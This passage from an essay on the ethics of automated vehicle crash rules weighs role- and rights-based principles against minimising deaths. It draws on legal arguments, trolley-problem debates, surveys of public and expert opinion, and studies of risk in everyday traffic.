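In the invented crash, these principles would keep the car on course, and the three people crossing would die. The car may not swerve towards the person on the pavement or into the wall, because the rule covers objects as well as people. Their crossing on red makes no difference. D'Amato and colleagues point out that the model American traffic code requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian, whatever its other provisions say, so people who break a traffic rule keep their protection. The three die only because they were already in the car's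 path, and the car would also stay on course if there were thirty of them.

D'Amato and colleagues admit that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome. But the principles keep a crash from spreading to people who were safe, and they don't require anyone to calculate what one person is worth compared with another. D'Amato and colleagues cite Thomson's point that rights trump utilities, but her 1985 paper supports them only in part, because in it she explains why a bystander may turn a trolley onto someone who was safe. Their rule is closer to the view she reached in 2008.

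It is also closer to Etienne's abstract than Ethical Valence Theory is, because it ignores personal traits and the number of victims. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes has since proposed making the duty of care the main safety goal of AV design, which would extend that duty to ordinary driving.

### What Etienne claims for his framework

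Etienne claims that his framework is coherent, complies with regulation, is explainable and easy to implement, and covers all the scenarios in the literature.

To be coherent, Etienne's approach would have to rank the three senses of role and decide whether passengers count as involved. Otherwise two manufacturers could follow it and still program opposite swerves.

The framework would satisfy one part of the regulations by ignoring personal traits. It would also have to avoid putting passengers ahead of people outside the vehicle, which the EU clause forbids. If it let three people die to protect one, its defenders would need to reconcile that with the German requirement to reduce harm.

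A rule is explainable if a court could check its reasons and a victim's family could understand them. Under the duty of care, "The car could not avoid her without endangering someone else" is a complete explanation. An explanation under Ethical Valence Theory would be longer, because it would have to include injury estimates, a speed threshold and a ranking of road users.

How easy the approach is to implement depends on whether a car can recognise roles in a fraction of a second. Telling a pavement from a road should be easier than judging who is involved in an emergency. A car following a rule based purely on roles would not need to predict how badly each person would be hurt, which Evans and colleagues found difficult partly because public crash databases often lack impact speeds. It would still have to predict whether it will hit someone, and its safety margins would need to be set carefully.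 D'Amato and colleagues warn that if the duty of care envelope is too large, the car may rule out swerves that would have avoided the crash.

The framework's boldest claim is that it covers every scenario. The Moral Machine alone could generate millions, but many of them differ only in people's personal traits, so a rule that ignores traits has far fewer cases to settle. The hard cases are those where everyone has the same role. Suppose the car must swerve onto one of two pavements, with one person on each. Their roles give no reason to favour either, so the framework would need something like a random choice. If there were five people on one pavement and one on the other, it would have to either count them after all or give the five no better chance than the one.

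## Objections to rules based on roles and rights

Other researchers have cited Etienne's 2022 article mainly as a criticism of the Moral Machine. *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević, 2023) lists it among works that find the experiment's dilemmas unrealistic, and *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) cites it for much the same complaint. *Moral Complexity in Traffic* (Cecchini and Dubljević, 2025) presents its own framework and does not mention Etienne's in the abstract. Nobody seems to have published a sustained reply to his proposal, so the objections below are to rules of this kind in general.

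### Letting more people die

A rule that ignores numbers can let many people die to protect one. Kirchmair, who criticised the German act for leaving dilemmas largely unregulated, objects to this on legal grounds. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states from killing intentionally, with narrow exceptions. It also requires them to take reasonable precautions against lethal dangers they know or should know about, including those from road traffic.

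Suppose a car is heading for five people and can swerve and kill one instead. If the law requires the swerve, the state is responsible for the one death, and if the law forbids it, the state abandons five people it could have saved. Choosing at random would kill fewer people than always staying on course, but more than always swerving. If there is no law, manufacturers decide. Kirchmair concludes that every option needs a justification, and that the duty to protect life may well favour saving the larger group, even when someone in the smaller group is almost certain to die. Kirchmair thinks Article 2 probably neither requires nor forbids such a rule, and that only a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights could settle the matter.

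Most German legal scholars reject this kind of trade. They read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a ban on offsetting lives against each other, and they can cite a Federal Constitutional Court judgment on hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. Kirchmair replies that all road users share a risk, whereas passengers on a hijacked plane and spectators in the stadium below do not. If road users had to choose a rule before knowing whether they would be among the five or the one, they would choose to save the five. A crash also usually involves probabilities of harm, while shooting down a plane means certain death for those on board.

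The argument from shared risk depends on people being about equally likely to end up in either position. Suppose the five are always in the road and the one is always on the pavement. Someone who never enters the road would gain nothing from the swerve and would take on a new risk, so a person's role matters. The German ethics commission accepted that minimising victims could be in everyone's interest if it reduced every road user's risk equally. But it also held that people who help create the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". Its members could not agree on a consistent justification, and the act's provisions on accident avoidance include no such rule.

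Kirchmair's argument is therefore strongest when everyone has the same role, for example when five people are crossing legally on one side of the road and one on the other. It gives much less support for driving onto the pavement. A legislature could protect uninvolved people absolutely and count lives in all other cases. That seems a sensible compromise, but Etienne could not easily accept it, since he rejects choosing victims by minimising total harm.

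### The trolley analogy

Etienne builds his framework by adapting the trolley problem, which many writers on AVs think is a poor guide to real crashes. Keeling (2019) answers four arguments for that view in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*.

One objection is that AVs will never face such dilemmas. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to choose its victim is unlikely to be in a dilemma, while a fast car would not have enough control to choose. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument but replies that an unreal case can still be informative. No real gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law, *PV = nRT*, still describes how the pressure, volume and temperature of real gases are related in a broad range of conditions. Trolley cases can be informative too, because they isolate one moral factor at a time. In Keeling's example,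 a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An AV can brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, which would kill him and save everyone else. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it must matter too.

Critics also argue that real crashes differ morally from trolley cases, which leave out who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling answers that a factor still matters when other factors matter too. A more serious difference is that outcomes are certain in trolley cases but not in real crashes. Keeling addresses this with the standard theory of decisions under risk. The car assigns a probability, *cr*(ωᵢ), to each possible state of the world, ω₁ to ωₙ, and a moral value, *u*(*x*ᵢ), to the outcome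 its action would have in that state. It then takes the action with the highest total of *cr*(ωᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ). People must decide what *u* should measure before they can calculate these totals, and trolley cases help them decide, for instance, whether killing is worse than letting die.

This reply works better for harms than for rights. If the formula gives violating a right a finite weight, saving enough lives will always outweigh it, so the right no longer has absolute priority. If the weight is infinite, the car may not do anything that has even a tiny chance of violating the right, so it could never drive. A defender of rights would have to say how large a risk must be before imposing it on someone wrongs them.

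The third argument is that rules drawn from trolley cases seem to require explicit instructions, while engineers increasingly rely on neural networks, which learn from data. Keeling concedes that this defeats proposals such as Derek Leben's algorithm, which chooses the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance of survival. A car may not know how many people are involved. But engineers and philosophers can use an account of what makes an action right when they make design decisions, even if the car does not follow it as a procedure. This defence is awkward for Etienne, who says that his framework is easy to implement and so seems to want a procedure. He could point to D'Amato and colleagues, who use boundaries around the car to turn a similar principle into explicit constraints.

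Finally, Himmelreich argues that people disagree about moral principles, so society needs a compromise rather than a moral answer. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because a society could accept an immoral rule. He adds that people accept the laws against murder and theft, even though the case for criminalising them rests partly on moral arguments.

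Keeling makes a good case that trolley cases are relevant, but they may not support the rule Etienne wants. Keeling cites as promising a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm, which forbids killing someone merely as a means to saving more people but can permit a killing that is only a side effect of whatever saves them. This rules out pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley but allows turning the trolley onto a side track. It also seems to allow swerving onto the pavement, since the swerve would save the people in the road whether or not anyone was on the pavement.

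The intuitions themselves are also open to doubt. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people object to pushing the man off the bridge, but a majority accept flipping a switch that drops him onto the track through a trapdoor. The trapdoor seems to make no moral difference. After decades of work, philosophers have found no widely accepted principle that fits all these reactions, and Shelly Kagan suspects that any principle that did would be full of morally irrelevant distinctions. If he is right, people can draw only a lesson about method from the trolley problem, which is that they should also distrust their reactions to particular crash dilemmas and reason from more general judgments.

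That would undercut Etienne's starting point without refuting his conclusion. One plausible general judgment is that killing someone sitting at a pavement café is worse than killing someone who has chosen to travel by car. Another is that people in cars should not shift their risks onto pedestrians and cyclists. But it is also plausible that killing many people is worse than killing a few, so the conflict over numbers remains.

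### Risk in ordinary traffic

Crash dilemmas are rare, but every car that overtakes a cyclist or takes a position in its lane affects how likely other people are to be hurt. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied such choices in a survey of Germans. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 small steps. The closer it came to either neighbour, the more likely it was to hit that neighbour, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a crash least likely overall. The 29 versions of the scenario varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars, whether one neighbour was a cyclist, and whether participants were to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car.

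On average, participants placed the car nearer the vehicle with fewer people, even though this made a crash more likely. The shift was modest. When the self-driving car was empty, participants moved it about 2.3 steps further from the fuller vehicle for each increase of one in the passenger ratio. They gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was clear only when the vehicle on the other side carried four or five people.

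Participants who imagined themselves on board made almost the same choices and so accepted extra risk for others. They seem to have understood that risk, because when Krügel and Uhl asked 51 of them to find the safest position for themselves, they placed the car almost exactly in the middle on average. Their choices contrast with the earlier finding that people want to ride in cars that protect their passengers, though these participants only imagined the risk. The sample is also less representative than it looks, because only 1,807 of the 4,104 people recruited answered both comprehension questions correctly and entered the study.

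A rule based on roles cannot easily guide these choices. The people in the two neighbouring cars have the same role, since they are all outside the self-driving car, obeying the law and not yet in danger. A strict rule against endangering uninvolved people would forbid the self-driving car from passing between the two cars at all. The best reply is to limit the risk a car may impose on anyone, much as D'Amato and colleagues do with a minimum distance. Within that limit, the self-driving car could give more room to the vehicle with more people without violating anyone's rights.

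Roles might still justify some differences within the limit. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists could deserve extra room because they impose less risk on others, which is a reason based on how people travel rather than who they are. But small differences in risk add up across a large fleet. Suppose a slightly different lane position raises a cyclist's risk of death from one in a hundred million to two in a hundred million each time a car passes. No single cyclist would notice, but over a billion passes, ten more cyclists would die. Legislators would have to consider these totals when they set the limit, even if the car's software never uses them.

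### Intentions

Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, thinks that most proposals for AVs overlook people who want to do harm. In his example, described in NC State's *What Ethical Models for Autonomous Vehicles Don’t Address*, an empty AV is about to crash into a car carrying five people and can avoid it only by swerving into a pedestrian. An AV programmed to minimise deaths would swerve. But the five might be terrorists exploiting that programming to kill the pedestrian, in which case one might want the AV to hit their car.

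Dubljević instead proposes the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, in which people judge an act by combining their evaluations of the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself and its consequences. For example, a driver who runs a red light to get out of an ambulance's way does something normally bad, but the intention is good, and so is the consequence of avoiding a collision. Cecchini and Dubljević adapt agent, deed and consequence to automated driving as driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk, respectively.

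The terrorist case is much less of a problem for rules based on roles than for minimising deaths. If the pedestrian is uninvolved, the AV must not swerve, so it hits the terrorists' car without needing any information about them. Attackers could exploit a role-based rule in other ways, such as by stepping into the road to make a car stop. Legislators could respond by withdrawing protection from people who deliberately create a danger, since creating a danger is arguably part of someone's role in the situation. But the car would have to distinguish malice from carelessness in a fraction of a second, and a mistake could kill an innocent person.

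Two studies have tested how much people care about the three parts in everyday traffic. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read two stories, one about a parent driving a child to school and one about a man taking a cat to the vet, and rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. The stories varied whether the driver was kind or cruel, obeyed a traffic rule, and had a minor accident. Obeying the rule accounted for 9.8% of the variation in ratings, character for 5.1% and the outcome for 3.8%. However, the statistical model explained almost none of the variation in the cat story, and in the school story alone, character mattered slightly more than obeying the rule.

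Cecchini and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of character. They showed the same two stories to 457 ethicists, as text or as computer-generated video. Ratings of good and bad drivers differed by 1.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 for good and bad outcomes and a negligible 0.07 for obeying or breaking the rule. The figure for rules averages opposite results, since ethicists who watched the videos preferred drivers who obeyed the rule, while those who read the text preferred drivers who broke it. In a second experiment, 146 students watched a wider set of scenes on a 360-degree screen. Character again had a large effect (1.16), and rules and outcomes had small ones (about 0.3 each).

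These results are weak evidence against rules that ignore intentions, because all the drivers were human, some were blatantly cruel, and nobody had to decide whom a car should hit. People can think badly of an abusive parent without thinking that a car should be more likely to hit him. Neither study provided good evidence that people's preferred moral theory changed how much weight they gave to character, rules or outcomes, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants common rules. Cecchini and colleagues caution that this agreement might not extend to matters of life and death.

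### Public and expert opinion

Legislators answer to voters, and most voters seem to want the number of people at risk to matter. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment in their second study, 81.6% still preferred to save the larger group, according to Paulo and colleagues. A law requiring cars to disregard numbers would be hard to defend to voters.

Paulo and colleagues think that such surveys have an important role in regulation despite their flaws. They respond to the complaint that the dilemmas are unrealistic by suggesting that what matters is how answers change between two similar cases, not the answer to either one. If many people respond differently when a single detail changes, that difference needs explaining. They claim only that nobody has given a decisive reason to disregard the surveys, not that this defence is conclusive. The trapdoor result also counts against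 the defence, because answers there seem to change consistently with a detail that has no moral importance.

A defender of rights can reply that rights exist to protect people when a majority would rather sacrifice them. This answers the objection only where someone has such a right, as a person on the pavement may. The reply is less convincing when everyone has the same role, and legislators then have little reason to override a large majority. Surveys could also help with questions that rights don't settle, such as how much risk people will accept from passing cars.

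The people who build AVs are divided too. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, including 33 who had worked directly on developing AVs and three who worked for regulators. They presented two scenarios. In one, a car coming round a blind bend had to hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder fell in front of a car. Its occupant would die if it carried straight on, and a pedestrian would die if it mounted the pavement to avoid the rock. The interviewers then changed details, such as by adding people to one side, to see whether the experts would change their minds and why.

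Seventeen experts appealed to saving more lives, though not always on principle. One argued that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so it is safer to give the group more space. Ten thought obeying the rules of the road was paramount, which fits a rule based on people's standing under traffic law. Another expert objected to counting lives because doctors may not take a healthy person's organs to save ten patients, an argument close to Thomson's about the surgeon. Milford and colleagues recruited people for their expertise and partly through personal referrals, so these numbers do not measure how common each view is in the industry. But the experts' disagreement suggests that without a common rule, a car's behavior in a crash could depend on which engineers programmed it.
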